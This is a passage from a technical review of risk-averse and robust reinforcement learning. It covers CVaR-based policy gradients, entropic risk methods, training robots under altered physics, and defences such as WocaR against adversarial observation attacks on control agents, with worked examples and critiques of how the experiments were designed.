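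where R_i is the return of episode i and q̂ is the estimated quantile at level α. The last sum is the direction that would make the actions in that episode more likely. The factor in front of it is never positive, so the algorithm only ever makes actions less likely. It pushes hardest against the actions in the episodes that fell furthest below the quantile.

For the same ten returns, with α = 0.2 and 90 as the quantile, the episodes that returned 40 and −50 get weights of −25 and −70, and the other eight get zero. In Luo and Delage's experiments, the agent learns from only four episodes in a batch of 20 at this level.

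The zero weights also cause the blindness to success mentioned in the opening section. If the agent reaches a goal once by luck, the update gives no weight to the actions that led there.

The gradient can also vanish. Luo and colleagues show this in a six-by-six maze adapted from one by Greenberg and colleagues. Each step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 10, and an episode stops after 100 steps. One red cell, on the shortest route to the goal, adds noise with a standard deviation of 30. An untrained agent that finds neither the goal nor the red cell has a return of −100 before discounting. When all of the worst episodes have this return, R_i − q̂ is zero for each of them, so the gradient is zero. Luo and colleagues found that the gradient was zero most of the time, and the agent never learned a reasonable route.

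The maze is easy for an ordinary algorithm and offers a clear choice between a safe route and a risky one. The detour around the red cell returns about zero every time. The short route has a slightly higher mean, but its CVaR at 0.1 is about 53 points below that mean. The standard CVaR algorithm fails here because it can't learn to reach the goal.

### Four ways to learn from every episode

Luo and colleagues start from the idea that an agent needs caution in only a few situations. A driver on an empty road can follow the same policy whether or not they worry about accidents. Their agent blends two policies,

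$$\pi(a\mid s) = w(s)\,\pi'(a\mid s) + (1-w(s))\,\pi^n(a\mid s),$$

where πⁿ is risk-neutral, π′ is adjustable, and w(s) is the weight on the adjustable policy in state s. IQL, the risk-neutral offline method from the previous section, trains πⁿ on all stored episodes. The CVaR gradient trains only π′ and w. Since πⁿ soon finds the goal, the worst returns are no longer all equal and the gradient reappears. In the maze, Luo and colleagues supplied πⁿ ready-made, and the agent learned to put a high weight on π′ only near the start, where the two routes separate.

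This works well if the cautious and risk-neutral policies agree almost everywhere. In LunarLander, supplying the mixture with a fully trained πⁿ from the start led to a suboptimal risk-averse policy. Luo and colleagues suspect that the network had been trained mostly on good risk-neutral flights, and so performed poorly near the flight paths a cautious agent would need.

Kim and Min's predictive CVaR, also from 2024, trains a second network to estimate the probability that an episode will end in the tail, given the current state and the reward so far. It multiplies each reward by this probability and then trains in the ordinary way. Rewards therefore keep most of their value in episodes that will probably end in the tail and little of it in safe episodes. Luo and Delage point out that the method depends on a prediction that may be hard for a network to learn.

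Return capping, which Mead and colleagues published in 2025, replaces each return R with the smaller of R and a cap q\*, then maximises the average. The cap should be the α-quantile of the return under the policy with the best CVaR. With a cap of 90, the ten returns become eight 90s, a 40 and a −50, with a mean of 71. The shortfall formula then gives a CVaR of 90 − (90 − 71)/0.2 = −5. At a fixed cap, each point gained in the capped mean adds five points to the formula's value. The agent still learns from good episodes, because a return of 90 or more counts as 90 rather than being ignored.

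At each step, the method rewards the agent with the change in the capped total, so that the agent gets a signal before the episode ends. If k_t is the reward collected up to step t, the new reward is min(k_t, q\*) − min(k_{t−1}, q\*). However, the researcher has to guess q\*, because it belongs to a policy that the agent hasn't found yet.

Luo and Delage's own method, CVaR-VaR, adds a quantile term to the objective:

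$$(1-\omega)\,\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha + \omega\,\mathbb{E}_{\beta\sim U[0,\alpha]}\left[\mathrm{VaR}_\beta\right].$$

CVaR is by definition the average of the quantiles below α, so the two terms have the same value, and ω changes how the agent learns without changing the goal. The first term uses the gradient above, while the second lets the agent learn from every step of every episode.

For the second term, a network predicts quantiles of the future return in each state. Each episode begins with a quantile level β drawn between 0 and α. After each reward, the algorithm calculates how much of the predicted quantile the agent still has to earn, then finds the level at which the network predicts that amount from the new state. A lucky reward thus lowers the level for the rest of the episode. If the current level is 0.2, the update raises an action's probability with weight 0.2 when a sampled outcome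 beats the network's prediction, and lowers it with weight 0.8 when the outcome falls short. These changes cancel on average if outcomes fall short one time in five, as predicted, so an action that falls short less often becomes more likely.

Luo and Delage have not proved that these updates converge from an arbitrary starting point. In LunarLander and InvertedPendulum they therefore use the quantile term only to boost early training, with ω at 0.5 for the first 40% or 25% of training and zero by the end. The network also represents the tail coarsely. It predicts ten quantiles, at 0.05, 0.15 and so on, so it cannot represent an outcome that occurs once in a hundred episodes separately from one that occurs once in twenty.

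### The 2026 tests on LunarLander and InvertedPendulum

Luo and Delage trained each method with ten seeds and updated the policy after every 20 episodes. They used a plain policy-gradient agent as the risk-neutral control. They left out CeSoR, which Greenberg and colleagues designed to address the same faults, because it requires control over the simulator's randomness. They plot learning curves of mean return, avoidance and CVaR.

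In the maze at a level of 0.1, CVaR-VaR quickly settled on the safe route. Return capping also reached high returns but did not find the safe route with every seed. Predictive CVaR improved at first and then collapsed, and the plain CVaR gradient failed as before.

In LunarLander, return capping and CVaR-VaR both learned to land well much faster than the plain CVaR gradient. The mixture method was only slightly better than the plain gradient, and predictive CVaR never learned a reasonable policy. Only CVaR-VaR came close to landing on the quiet left side 100% of the time, and it had the highest CVaR at 0.2.

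As a rough calculation, suppose a good landing returns 270, Luo and Delage's cap for return capping on this task. A lander that always chooses the left then has a CVaR at 0.2 of 270, and one that always chooses the right has 130. A lander with no preference lands on each side half the time and has a CVaR of about 173. Avoidance rates in this task should therefore be compared with a baseline of about 50%, not zero. Luo and colleagues checked for a preference in 2024 and found that the risk-neutral part of their mixture preferred neither side.

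In InvertedPendulum, the plain CVaR gradient learned to balance slowly but kept strongly to the side without reward noise. Predictive CVaR and return capping achieved high returns but did not consistently avoid the noisy region. The mixture method learned faster than the plain gradient but more slowly than the other methods. CVaR-VaR balanced well and avoided the noisy region, which gave it a high CVaR.

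Return capping may have been at a disadvantage here. A pendulum that balances on the quiet side for all 300 steps returns 300 every time, so 300 is the correct cap. Luo and Delage tried 230, 250, 270 and 290, and used 230. Under that cap, a quiet pendulum earns nothing more after step 230, and the further its total rises above the cap, the less noise can lower its capped return. This could partly explain why the agent only weakly avoids the noisy region, and a run with a cap of 300 would show whether it does. Luo and Delage also removed the original method's reuse of old episodes so that they could compare all the policy-gradient methods on equal terms.

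In the 2024 tests, Luo and colleagues included the IQN rule and Lim and Malik's correction to it, both adapted to continuous torques. Neither learned a reasonable policy in LunarLander or worked well on the MuJoCo tasks. Luo and colleagues attribute these failures to the methods' objectives, which differ from static CVaR. That explanation does not fit InvertedPendulum, because the IQN rule and static CVaR favour the same policy from any point on the noise-free side: balancing there gives the highest possible mean return with no spread. The poor results on that task must have come from how the agents learned.

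### Symmetric noise and rare harm

If a pendulum spends all 300 steps on the noisy side, the noise gives its return a standard deviation of 10 × √300, or about 173 points. The mean return is still 300. The return is normally distributed, so its CVaR at 0.2 is 1.4 standard deviations below the mean, or about 58. By this measure, balancing perfectly in the noise is no better than always falling after 58 quiet steps, so the incentive to stay out of the noise is very strong.

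The avoidance rate and CVaR measure different things, because the spread of returns grows with the square root of the time spent in the noise. A pendulum that spends 30 of its 300 steps there has an avoidance rate of 90%, but its CVaR is 223, a drop about a third as large as if it had stayed in the noise throughout. At 150 steps the CVaR is 129. An avoidance curve that levels off near 90% can therefore make a policy look better than its CVaR would.

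More importantly, the noise is frequent and doesn't lower the average reward. Half of all noisy steps give more reward than usual, and a pendulum that stays in the region is as likely to finish above 400 as below 200. The risk is visible in every episode, so an agent can detect it after a few attempts. Any penalty on spread would also be enough to discourage the agent from staying there. The episode total is bell-shaped, as with the speed penalties on HalfCheetah, so learning the exact shape of the tail doesn't help.

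The region could instead pay a bonus of 0.1 points per step, with a one-in-10,000 chance at each step of losing 1,000. The mean effect is still zero and the standard deviation per step is still 10. An agent that keeps the pendulum in this region gets a return of 330 in 97% of episodes and about −670 in nearly all of the others. The CVaR at 0.2 is 180, so a risk-averse agent should still prefer the quiet side, where the return is a certain 300.

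This version would be much harder to learn. A batch of 20 episodes contains 6,000 steps and has a 55% chance of never including the large loss. In such a batch, the dangerous side would look strictly better than the safe one, even to an agent that considers only the worst episodes. None of the methods above has been tested on this version, although it needs only a different random draw in the same simulator.

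### Robots that wander near the origin

HalfCheetah and Ant normally earn reward for running forward, so an agent would have no reason to enter a noisy region behind it. Luo and colleagues therefore rewarded movement away from the origin in either direction and made the reward noisy beyond −3. They reported the robot's final position because the return does not show which way it went. The mixture agent ran away from the noise. The agent trained with the plain CVaR gradient stayed close to the origin, which Luo and colleagues count as a failure to learn.

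A robot that never gets three units from its starting point never enters the noisy region, so it would score perfectly on the share of steps spent outside the noise. The measure has this weakness because the task puts the starting point in the safe area, where an incompetent robot stays anyway.

Luo and Delage dropped both robots in 2026 for a related reason, although Luo had helped to build the earlier tasks. They observed that agents can earn high returns while wandering near the origin, "which obscures meaningful notions of risk-averse behavior". A high return with a low share of noisy steps would therefore not show that the agent had learned to avoid the risk by running the other way. They also concede that designing tasks with well-defined and practically relevant risk-averse goals is "itself a nontrivial research problem", and leave it outside their paper.

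### Entropic risk on the same robots

Granados and Pacheco used HalfCheetah and Ant the same year, along with Swimmer. Their algorithm, rsEAC, maximises the entropic risk measure. Their β has the opposite sign to the one in the opening section, so the agent is risk-averse when β is negative and risk-seeking when it is positive.

Earlier methods trained a critic to predict the average of the exponential exp(βR), where R is the return. This average quickly falls outside the range of computer arithmetic. With β = −1 and a return of 300, the critic would have to predict about 10⁻¹³⁰, which a standard network can't distinguish from zero. In rsEAC, the network predicts the exponent instead. The algorithm rescales the exponentials within each batch and clips the exponents to keep a few samples from dominating the update. The rest of the design comes from TD3.

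On InvertedPendulum, Granados and Pacheco trained rsEAC with β = −1 and β = 1, using five seeds for each. The risk-averse agent avoided the noisy region, the risk-seeking agent preferred it, and both balanced well. This difference is good evidence that the risk setting caused the behaviour, because a defect in the task would probably have affected both agents in the same way. R-AC, an older entropic method, learned poor policies at both settings.

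They then tested the risk-averse version on the three robots, with ten seeds each, and compared it with R-AC, the mean-Gini algorithm and MVPI. rsEAC spent little time in the noisy regions, and its average returns were comparable to those of the other methods. It beat R-AC on every task, and did about as well as MVPI overall and better on Ant. Granados and Pacheco report no CVaR or other tail measure, and they don't include a risk-neutral agent in this comparison.

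If each step in the noisy region adds independent normal noise with standard deviation σ, the entropic value of that noise is βσ²/2. Without discounting, the agent therefore has exactly the same objective as if the region imposed a fixed penalty at every step. On HalfCheetah, with σ = 10 and β = −0.01, one of the three settings that Granados and Pacheco tried, the penalty is half a point. An ordinary TD3 agent in a region with that penalty would have nearly the same incentive and would be a useful control. MVPI's penalty on squared deviations also acts like a fixed penalty per step here, which is consistent with its similar results.

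The exponential would matter if the harm were rare. At β = −0.01, the one-in-10,000 loss of 1,000 points incurs a penalty of about 116 points per step, even though its mean and variance match those of the normal noise. But rsEAC might not learn this penalty. Other things being equal, a step with that loss should get about 22,000 times the weight of an ordinary step in the critic's update, and the clipping used on these robots limits this to at most 148 times. Clipping stabilises training, but it would also weaken the signal from the rare losses that distinguish entropic risk from a penalty on variance.

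Luo and Delage's objection about wandering also applies here, although not equally to all three robots. Granados and Pacheco write that they made speed count as positive in both directions. Taken literally, this means that a cheetah shuttling between −2 and 2 earns as much as one that runs away at the same speed, and it never enters the noisy region beyond −3. On Swimmer and Ant the noise begins only 0.5 from the origin, so a robot that wandered to both sides would often enter it. Granados and Pacheco plot only the average return and the share of noisy steps, which don't show whether the HalfCheetah robot ran from the noise or stayed near its starting point. Its final position, which Luo and colleagues had plotted in 2024, would show this.

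## Locomotion with changed mass and other altered physics

Another group of tests changes the physics of the robot or its surroundings, rather than changing the reward with random penalties or noisy regions. A researcher trains a policy in simulation, then makes the torso heavier or the floor more slippery and measures how far the return falls. These tests are useful because engineers often train a policy in a simulator and then use it on a real machine that never quite matches the simulation.

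The altered mass stays the same for the whole episode, and the agent usually isn't told about it. The agent's uncertainty is therefore about the physics of its environment, while risk-aware algorithms are designed to guard against random bad outcomes. The link between CVaR and robustness described in the opening section explains why these algorithms could still help.

### CVaR as the worst average under a limited change

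Chow, Tamar and colleagues (2015), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Decision-Making*, start from a third formula for CVaR. For returns instead of costs, it reads

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(X) = \min_{\xi}\ \mathbb{E}[\xi X], \qquad 0 \le \xi \le \tfrac{1}{\alpha},\quad \mathbb{E}[\xi] = 1.$$

Here ξ multiplies the probability of each outcome. We can think of ξ as chosen by an opponent who makes bad outcomes more likely and good ones less likely, but can't raise any probability by more than a factor of 1/α. The opponent does the most harm by applying the full factor to the worst fraction α of outcomes and ruling out the rest. The resulting average return is the CVaR.

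Chow and colleagues then let the opponent multiply the probability of each transition in an episode by a factor, provided that the product of the factors along any one episode is at most 1/α. In the two-step task from the opening section, the agent loses 10 points with probability 0.1 at each step. At α = 0.1 the product can be at most ten, so the opponent can make the first loss certain but must then leave the probability of the second at 0.1. The average return is −10 − 1 = −11, which is the static CVaR. If the opponent could use a factor of ten at each step, it would make both losses certain, and the return would be −20, which is the iterated CVaR.

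The opponent can only reweight events that were already possible, because zero times any factor is still zero. MuJoCo is deterministic, so the slightly different state that a heavier Hopper moves to had probability zero in the original simulation. For an agent trained on a single body, the theorem therefore doesn't guarantee any protection against a heavier torso, however low α is. If the agent samples its torques at random, the opponent can reweight the resulting states, but varying Hopper's three torques can't reproduce every effect of added weight.

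### Ten robot bodies

Making the body random during training avoids this problem. Suppose each episode uses one of ten equally likely bodies, and a policy's average returns on them are 3,300, 3,280, 3,250, 3,200, 3,150, 3,100, 3,000, 2,800, 1,500 and 700. The mean is 2,728. At α = 0.2, the opponent can multiply a body's probability by up to five, from 10% to 50%. It puts 50% on each of the two worst bodies, which lowers the average to 1,100, the CVaR. Training for this CVaR means improving the policy on those two bodies and ignoring the other eight until the return on one of them falls below that of either of the two.

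The policy is then guaranteed to average at least 1,100 on any mixture of the ten bodies in which no body makes up more than half. A fleet made up entirely of the worst body falls outside that guarantee and averages 700, even though the agent trained on that body. Covering it would mean allowing the body's probability to rise by a factor of ten, which requires α = 0.1. An eleventh body, heavier than the others, had probability zero in training, so no value of α covers it, and whether the policy works on it would have to be tested by experiment.

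### EPOpt on Hopper and HalfCheetah

*EPOpt* (Rajeswaran, Ghotra and colleagues, 2016) presents a training algorithm based on this idea. In each round, the algorithm draws 240 bodies, runs one episode of up to 1,000 steps on each, and updates the policy using only the worst fraction ε of the episodes, which is 24 episodes at ε = 0.1. The update uses TRPO, the predecessor of PPO. Because starting with so few episodes made learning unstable, the Hopper runs at each setting of ε used all 240 episodes for the first 100 rounds and only the worst fraction for the next 100.

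They varied four properties of each robot, drawing values from bell curves centred on the middle of these ranges:

| Property | Hopper | HalfCheetah |
|---|---:|---:|
| Mass | 3–9 | 3–9 |
| Ground friction | 1.5–2.5 | 0.3–0.7 |
| Joint damping | 1.0–4.0 | 0.5–2.5 |
| Joint inertia | 0.5–1.5 | 0.05–0.2 |

Their HalfCheetah episodes ended if the head dropped too low, so this cheetah could fail much as Hopper does.

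When they varied only Hopper's torso mass, policies that TRPO had trained on a single mass of 3, 6 or 9 fell over at even slightly different masses. EPOpt's policy worked almost uniformly well across the masses tested. With all four properties varying, Rajeswaran and colleagues tested Hopper on a grid of bodies and published percentiles of the return, which few of the locomotion studies so far have done:

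| Training | Mean | 5th percentile | 10th percentile | Median |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One average body | 1,710 | 352 | 414 | 1,323 |
| Many bodies, all episodes | 3,224 | 1,198 | 1,354 | 3,461 |
| Many bodies, worst 20% | 3,097 | 1,527 | 1,833 | 3,362 |
| Many bodies, worst 10% | 3,063 | 1,618 | 2,848 | 3,286 |
| Many bodies, worst 5% | 2,889 | 1,662 | 2,633 | 2,939 |

Varying the body nearly doubled the mean return without any risk aversion. Concentrating on the worst tenth of episodes then lowered the mean by 5% but more than doubled the 10th percentile. This trade-off is much larger than most of those on the penalised tasks.

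The gain shrinks further down the tail. A Hopper that moves forward for the whole episode without falling earns a return of roughly 2,500, so with a 5th percentile of 1,618, more than one test in twenty probably still ended in a fall. Training on the worst 5% raised that percentile by only 44 points, although each update then used just 12 episodes.

The table also isn't detailed enough to calculate the CVaR exactly. If the lowest possible return is about zero, the percentiles are consistent with a CVaR at 0.1 between 809 and 2,233 for the worst-10% policy and between 599 and 1,276 for the all-episodes policy. The worst-10% policy very likely has the higher CVaR, but the ranges overlap because the table doesn't show how low returns fell in the worst 5% of episodes.

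Testing on a grid also weights the masses differently from training. If the grid is evenly spaced, a quarter of its masses are below 3.75 or above 8.25, but the training distribution, a bell curve cut off at 3 and 9, produces such masses only about 9% of the time. The test is therefore harsher than training, which makes the result more impressive, but the 10th percentile in the table isn't the tail that the algorithm was optimising.

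Rajeswaran and colleagues tested a policy on bodies outside its training family. They trained it with the torso mass fixed at 6 and the other three properties varied, then tested it on other masses. It worked across a broad range of them, but less well than a policy trained on varied masses. Training with varied friction and damping apparently produced a gait that also tolerates extra weight, which the theorem doesn't predict.

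One proposal for a robot far outside the family of bodies used in training is to collect data on the robot and shift the family towards bodies that would explain the data. In one test, Hopper exceeded 2,500 points after 5 episodes on the new body and had a good policy after 11, whereas TRPO was estimated to need more than 20,000 episodes from scratch. This method needs very little data, but on a real machine the risk of damage would be concentrated in those first few episodes.

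### Noise on the torques

Singh, Zhang and Chen (2020), in *Improving Robustness via Risk Averse Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, left the robot's body unchanged and disturbed its motors instead, adding normally distributed noise to the torques during testing at four levels, including zero. Their agent has a distributional critic and a deterministic policy, and picks torques by the CVaR of the predicted return. The tasks were HalfCheetah, Walker2d and BipedalWalker, a two-legged robot from a simpler simulator.

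Their α scale is the reverse of the one used so far. Zero is risk-neutral, 0.1 means averaging the worst 90% of returns, and 0.5 means averaging the worst half. On HalfCheetah the agent at 0.1, which is only slightly risk-averse, did best at every noise level. On Walker2d the agent at 0.5 was the most robust to noise, and the risk-neutral one was the most sensitive. On BipedalWalker every risk-averse agent beat the risk-neutral one even without noise, which again suggests that the risk-averse agents learned better.

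The two MuJoCo tasks seem to offer the critic no risk to learn about. The simulator is deterministic, and the critic's training target assumes that the policy will act without noise from the next step on, so each state and action leads to a single return. A perfect critic would therefore predict no spread, CVaR would equal the mean at every level, and all the agents would choose the same torques. The differences between them must come largely from errors in the critic, so the "risk-averse" agents were probably responding to uncertainty in the critic's estimates rather than to randomness in the task. Avoiding actions with uncertain estimates may well still produce a sturdier gait.

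Singh and colleagues ran 1,000 test episodes for each of five seeds and plotted the whole distribution of returns, which is the right kind of data for judging a tail. However, they published the results as curves, without quantiles or CVaR figures. Torque noise is also a poor substitute for extra mass, because noise pushes the robot in different directions from step to step, while a heavy torso always drags in the same direction.

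### CPPO

*Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (Ying, Zhou and colleagues, 2022) kept average return as the goal and made CVaR a constraint. Its algorithm, CPPO, is PPO with an added penalty that grows when returns in the worst episodes fall short of a threshold. The threshold rises as the robot improves during training. For instance, the worst 10% of episodes in one round might have to average as much as the worst 20% did in the previous round.

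Their argument for robustness rests on the gap between a policy's values in its best and worst states, which they call the value function range, V̂. If 𝒫 and 𝒫̂ are the original and altered transition probabilities, they prove that the average discounted return J changes by at most

$$|J - \hat J| \le \frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\,\max_{s,a} \mathrm{TV}(\mathcal P, \hat{\mathcal P})\;\hat V.$$

Ying and colleagues say that their mass experiments agree with this bound, because returns fell further as the mass changed more. But in a deterministic simulator, the total variation distance between two different next states is always 1, so the bound is the same for a torso 1% heavier and one twice as heavy. The bound is also very loose. For a Hopper whose discounted value ranges from near 0 just before a fall to 300 in full stride, it allows a loss of up to 59,400 points, although the most the Hopper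 could lose is about 300.

Ten policies were trained with each method on each of five MuJoCo tasks. The table gives average returns on the unaltered robots for CPPO, PPO and PG-CMDP, an earlier method based on CVaR.

| Task | CPPO | PPO | PG-CMDP |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 3,515 | 3,372 | 7 |
| HalfCheetah | 3,681 | 3,245 | 929 |
| Walker2d | 3,194 | 2,946 | 597 |
| Swimmer | 183 | 122 | 55 |
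| Hopper | 3,145 | 2,726 | 1,039 |

CPPO led on every task even when the robots were undisturbed. Its largest lead, 50%, was on Swimmer, a robot that moves through fluid and can't fall over, so caution about disasters probably doesn't explain that lead. Ying and colleagues suggest that penalising poor episodes also raises average performance.

They then changed the masses of HalfCheetah, Walker2d, Swimmer and Hopper without retraining. Every method lost some return. CPPO kept a higher average than the others, most clearly on Swimmer and Hopper, where its advantage over PPO had been largest before the change. CPPO could keep that advantage even if it lost as much return as PPO. A fairer test of robustness would compare the losses, or stop training the better agent once its return matched the other's.

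A small loss is weak evidence of robustness on its own, though, because a robot that can barely walk has little return to lose. PG-CMDP and the simplest baseline, a plain policy gradient, lost little return when the mass changed, which Ying and colleagues attribute to the low value of all states under both methods.

Results were much the same when the robot's observations were disturbed. With random noise, CPPO was clearly ahead on Swimmer and Hopper, and with adversarial errors it was ahead on HalfCheetah too. CPPO constrains CVaR, but all these results are curves of average return, so its CVaR has not been published for any of the disturbances.

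### Bad luck within a changed world

Rigter (2022), in *Risk-Sensitive and Robust Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Planning*, explains that robust methods usually look for the policy with the best expected return in the worst plausible world. This guards against uncertainty about which world the policy will run in, but gives no extra weight to bad luck within that world. He considers this natural when the policy will run many times in the same world, because good and bad runs average out. However, the runs don't average out if one bad run destroys the robot.

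Suppose a heavier Hopper averages 2,700 points. It might score 2,700 every time, or it might score 3,000 in nine episodes out of ten and fall immediately in the tenth, scoring about zero. A plot of average return against mass shows the same point in both cases, but the CVaR at 0.1 is 2,700 in the first case and about zero in the second.

EPOpt is better than most of these methods in this respect, partly by accident. Its stated objective averages the return on each body before selecting the worst bodies. But the algorithm runs one episode per body and keeps the worst episodes, so an unlucky start on an easy body can count too. Rajeswaran and colleagues also measured the 10th percentile of the return over different starting positions, separately for each combination of mass and friction. For EPOpt, it was nearly the same as the average. This suggests that its remaining failures came mainly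 from particular bodies, although a 10th percentile can miss failures that occur in fewer than 10% of episodes.

### Test suites of 2025 and 2026

Researchers have long complained that each robustness paper uses different disturbances. *Robust Gymnasium* (Gu, Shi and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with a common suite of more than 60 tasks in which users can disturb the observations, the actions or the environment. The disturbances can be random or adversarial, and can be applied at every step or only occasionally. One adversarial option uses a large language model to generate false observations, which hurt PPO's performance on Ant more than random noise did.

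Gu and colleagues varied gravity and wind in Ant, and torso and foot length in Hopper. OMPO, an algorithm designed for changing dynamics, performed significantly worse under these variations than in an unchanging environment. Because the variations were present in both training and testing, the result shows the difficulty of learning under changing dynamics, not how a trained agent handles dynamics it hasn't seen. In HalfCheetah, they did test agents on unfamiliar conditions, by adding noise to observations and actions only after training. PPO and SAC deteriorated faster in that test than when they had trained with the noise.

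The suite makes tests of tail risk easier to run, but its first results don't include any. Gu and colleagues mention CVaR as a possible measure of robustness but usually report ordinary performance, and none of the algorithms they compare optimises CVaR.

Later studies test a wider range of physical changes. *Localized Dynamics-Aware Domain Adaptation for Off-Dynamics Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) multiplies gravity or friction by 0.1, 0.5, 2 or 5, and also resizes limbs. *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts* (2025) distinguishes training data recorded on a different robot from physics that change after training, two problems that are easy to confuse. *Post-Hoc Robustness for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its changes to Hopper's mass and friction from an older study by Pinto and colleagues, to avoid choosing settings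 that favor its own method. It averages results over 20 episodes per policy, so it again doesn't show how bad the worst episodes are.

A change can also be too harsh to be a useful test. *GEM* (2026) rescales body masses after training, and in AntMaze, where a four-legged robot has to reach a goal in a maze, every method's score dropped to nearly zero. The paper sensibly draws no conclusions from that result.

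*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has the best design for testing policies beyond the training family. It scales the mass or friction of Hopper and Walker by factors from 0.44 to 2.25. Twenty tasks with factors between 0.66 and 1.52 count as familiar, and ten more lie well outside that range, with factors below 0.53 or above 1.95. With this split, running many episodes on each of the ten outer tasks and computing a CVaR for each task would show both how far beyond the familiar range a policy stays cautious and how bad its worst episodes become there.

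### A broken joint

Even the outer bodies in that design are heavier or lighter versions of the same working robot. All their joints respond, and their mass is different from the first step, so the robot can often manage by slightly adjusting its usual gait. If one of Hopper's three joints seizes mid-hop, the robot suddenly loses that joint's torque, and the right response may be a different movement, such as stopping. Good results across a range of masses are therefore weak evidence that a robot can cope with a broken joint. Gu and colleagues mention a malfunctioning leg as a hazard for one of their sets of tasks, and their software allows abrupt disturbances, but their experiments with altered physics vary gravity, wind and body shape.

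Adding broken joints to the training family at a realistic rate would not help much. If one body in 1,000 has a broken joint, a round of 240 episodes has a 79% chance of containing none. At α = 0.1, the theorem covers failure rates only up to ten times higher, or one in 100. Once a robot's joint has broken, the probability of a broken joint is 1, and covering that would require α = 0.001.

A designer could instead give a tenth of the training robots a broken joint. EPOpt would then sample about 24 of them per round and, if they did badly, train mostly on them. But the designer has to anticipate the failure and simulate it well, and the CVaR would measure risk over an artificial mixture of robots rather than the risk in actual use.

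## Disturbed observations in locomotion and Atari

Most of the tests so far suit either robots or video games. One protocol works for both because it changes only what the agent observes, not the rewards or the physics. In the simulated Hopper task, the agent receives slightly wrong joint angles and velocities and chooses its torques from those, but the disturbance doesn't directly change the robot's actual state.

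At every step, an attacker, a program designed to lower the agent's return, may change each entry of the observation by at most ε. This bound is usually 0.075 for Hopper, 0.05 for Walker2d, and 0.15 for HalfCheetah and Ant. For Atari it is usually 3/255, or three of a pixel's 255 steps of brightness. Researchers report the average return under attack. Unlike random sensor noise, which doesn't depend on what the agent does, the attacker's changes are chosen to hurt one particular policy as much as possible.

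The best-known defence tested on both suites is WocaR-RL (worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning), which Liang, Sun and colleagues introduced in *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022). They distinguish two weaknesses. A network may output a very different action when its input changes slightly, or a policy may lead the agent to places where even a slightly wrong action is disastrous. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the second weakness with two bridges across a valley. The short, narrow bridge is better in clear weather, but the long, wide one is better in fog. A network that reacts more smoothly to its input may still choose the narrow bridge.

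### The SA, RADIAL and ATLA defences

Liang and colleagues compared WocaR with three families of defences. The SA (state-adversarial) methods, which Huan Zhang and colleagues published in 2020, penalise the largest change in the agent's action that an allowed error could cause. RADIAL, by Oikarinen and colleagues, trains on a pessimistic version of the usual objective, in which errors make good actions as unlikely and bad actions as likely as the bound permits. Both treat each step separately, so they make the network less sensitive to errors but don't steer the agent towards the wide bridge.

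ATLA (Alternating Training with Learned Adversaries) takes later consequences into account. It alternates between training an attacker by reinforcement learning and training the agent against that attacker. The attacker must also train in the simulator, which roughly doubles the training required. In a variant called PA-ATLA, the attacker only chooses a target action for the agent, and a gradient calculation then finds an allowed error that pushes the agent towards that action.

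### How WocaR estimates and raises the worst value

WocaR does without a trained attacker. False observations can do harm only through the actions they cause, so let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that the agent would take in state s for some allowed observation. The worst value of an action then satisfies

$$\underline{Q}(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[ r + \gamma \min_{a' \in A_{\text{adv}}(s')} \underline{Q}(s',a') \right].$$

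This equation takes the minimum over only the actions that an attacker could cause at the next state, whereas ordinary Q-learning takes the maximum over all actions. Liang and colleagues prove that its solution is the agent's value under the strongest possible attack within the bound. They train an extra network, the worst-attack critic, to estimate this value from steps the agent has already recorded.

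The exact set A_adv is hard to compute, so WocaR uses convex relaxation, which passes a whole range of inputs through the network layer by layer and gives lower and upper limits for each output. For a robot, the range between these limits contains every torque an attacker could cause, along with some it couldn't. Minimising over this larger set can't raise the result, so in theory the solution is a lower bound on the worst value. WocaR then searches the range for the worst torque with 50 steps of gradient descent.

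WocaR trains the policy by adding the worst value, multiplied by a weight κ, to PPO's usual measure of how good an action was. The weight rises during training to 0.8 on three of the robots and 0.5 on Ant. Suppose the narrow bridge returns 100 with correct observations and 0 under the strongest attack, while the wide bridge returns 90 and 80. An agent trained with PPO alone would take the narrow bridge, which returns 10 more when observations are correct. With κ at 0.8, the narrow bridge is worth 100 and the wide one 90 + 0.8 × 80 = 154, so the agent takes the wide one.

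Finally, WocaR applies the SA penalty more strongly in states where the choice of action matters most. The weight of a state is

$$w(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a).$$

In Pong, this weight is high when the ball is near the agent's paddle and low when the choice of action would barely affect the score. The version for robots uses a similar difference that is easier to compute with PPO.

### Results on four robots

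Liang and colleagues tested each agent with random errors and four attacks. The MAD attack (maximal action difference) uses the error that changes the action most, whatever the consequences. Robust SARSA steers the agent towards actions that a learned critic rates poorly. SA-RL and PA-AD train attackers by reinforcement learning, as ATLA and PA-ATLA do. For each attack that uses reinforcement learning, Liang and colleagues trained 100 attackers per agent and reported the lowest average return. They also trained 30 agents with each method and reported one with middling performance, because results varied so much between training runs.

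Each cell gives the average return without any disturbance, followed by the lowest average under any of the attacks.

| Agent | HalfCheetah | Hopper | Walker2d | Ant |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| PPO | 7,117 / −660 | 3,167 / 160 | 4,472 / 804 | 5,687 / −2,580 |
| SA | 3,632 / 2,512 | 3,705 / 856 | 4,487 / 1,042 | 4,292 / −1,296 |
| RADIAL | 4,724 / 2,674 | 3,740 / 1,439 | 5,251 / 1,395 | 5,076 / 1,544 |
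| ATLA | 6,157 / 2,576 | 3,291 / 1,232 | 3,842 / 1,224 | 5,359 / 220 |
| PA-ATLA | 6,289 / 3,840 | 3,449 / 1,529 | 4,178 / 2,248 | 5,469 / 2,986 |
| WocaR | 6,032 / 4,269 | 3,616 / 2,390 | 4,156 / 2,722 | 5,596 / 3,164 |

WocaR had the highest return under attack on all four robots, although attacks reduced its return by 29% to 43%. Without attacks, its return was 14% above PPO's on Hopper, 15% below on HalfCheetah, and below by smaller margins on the other two. In a separate experiment, raising κ increased WocaR's return under attack but lowered its return without attacks.

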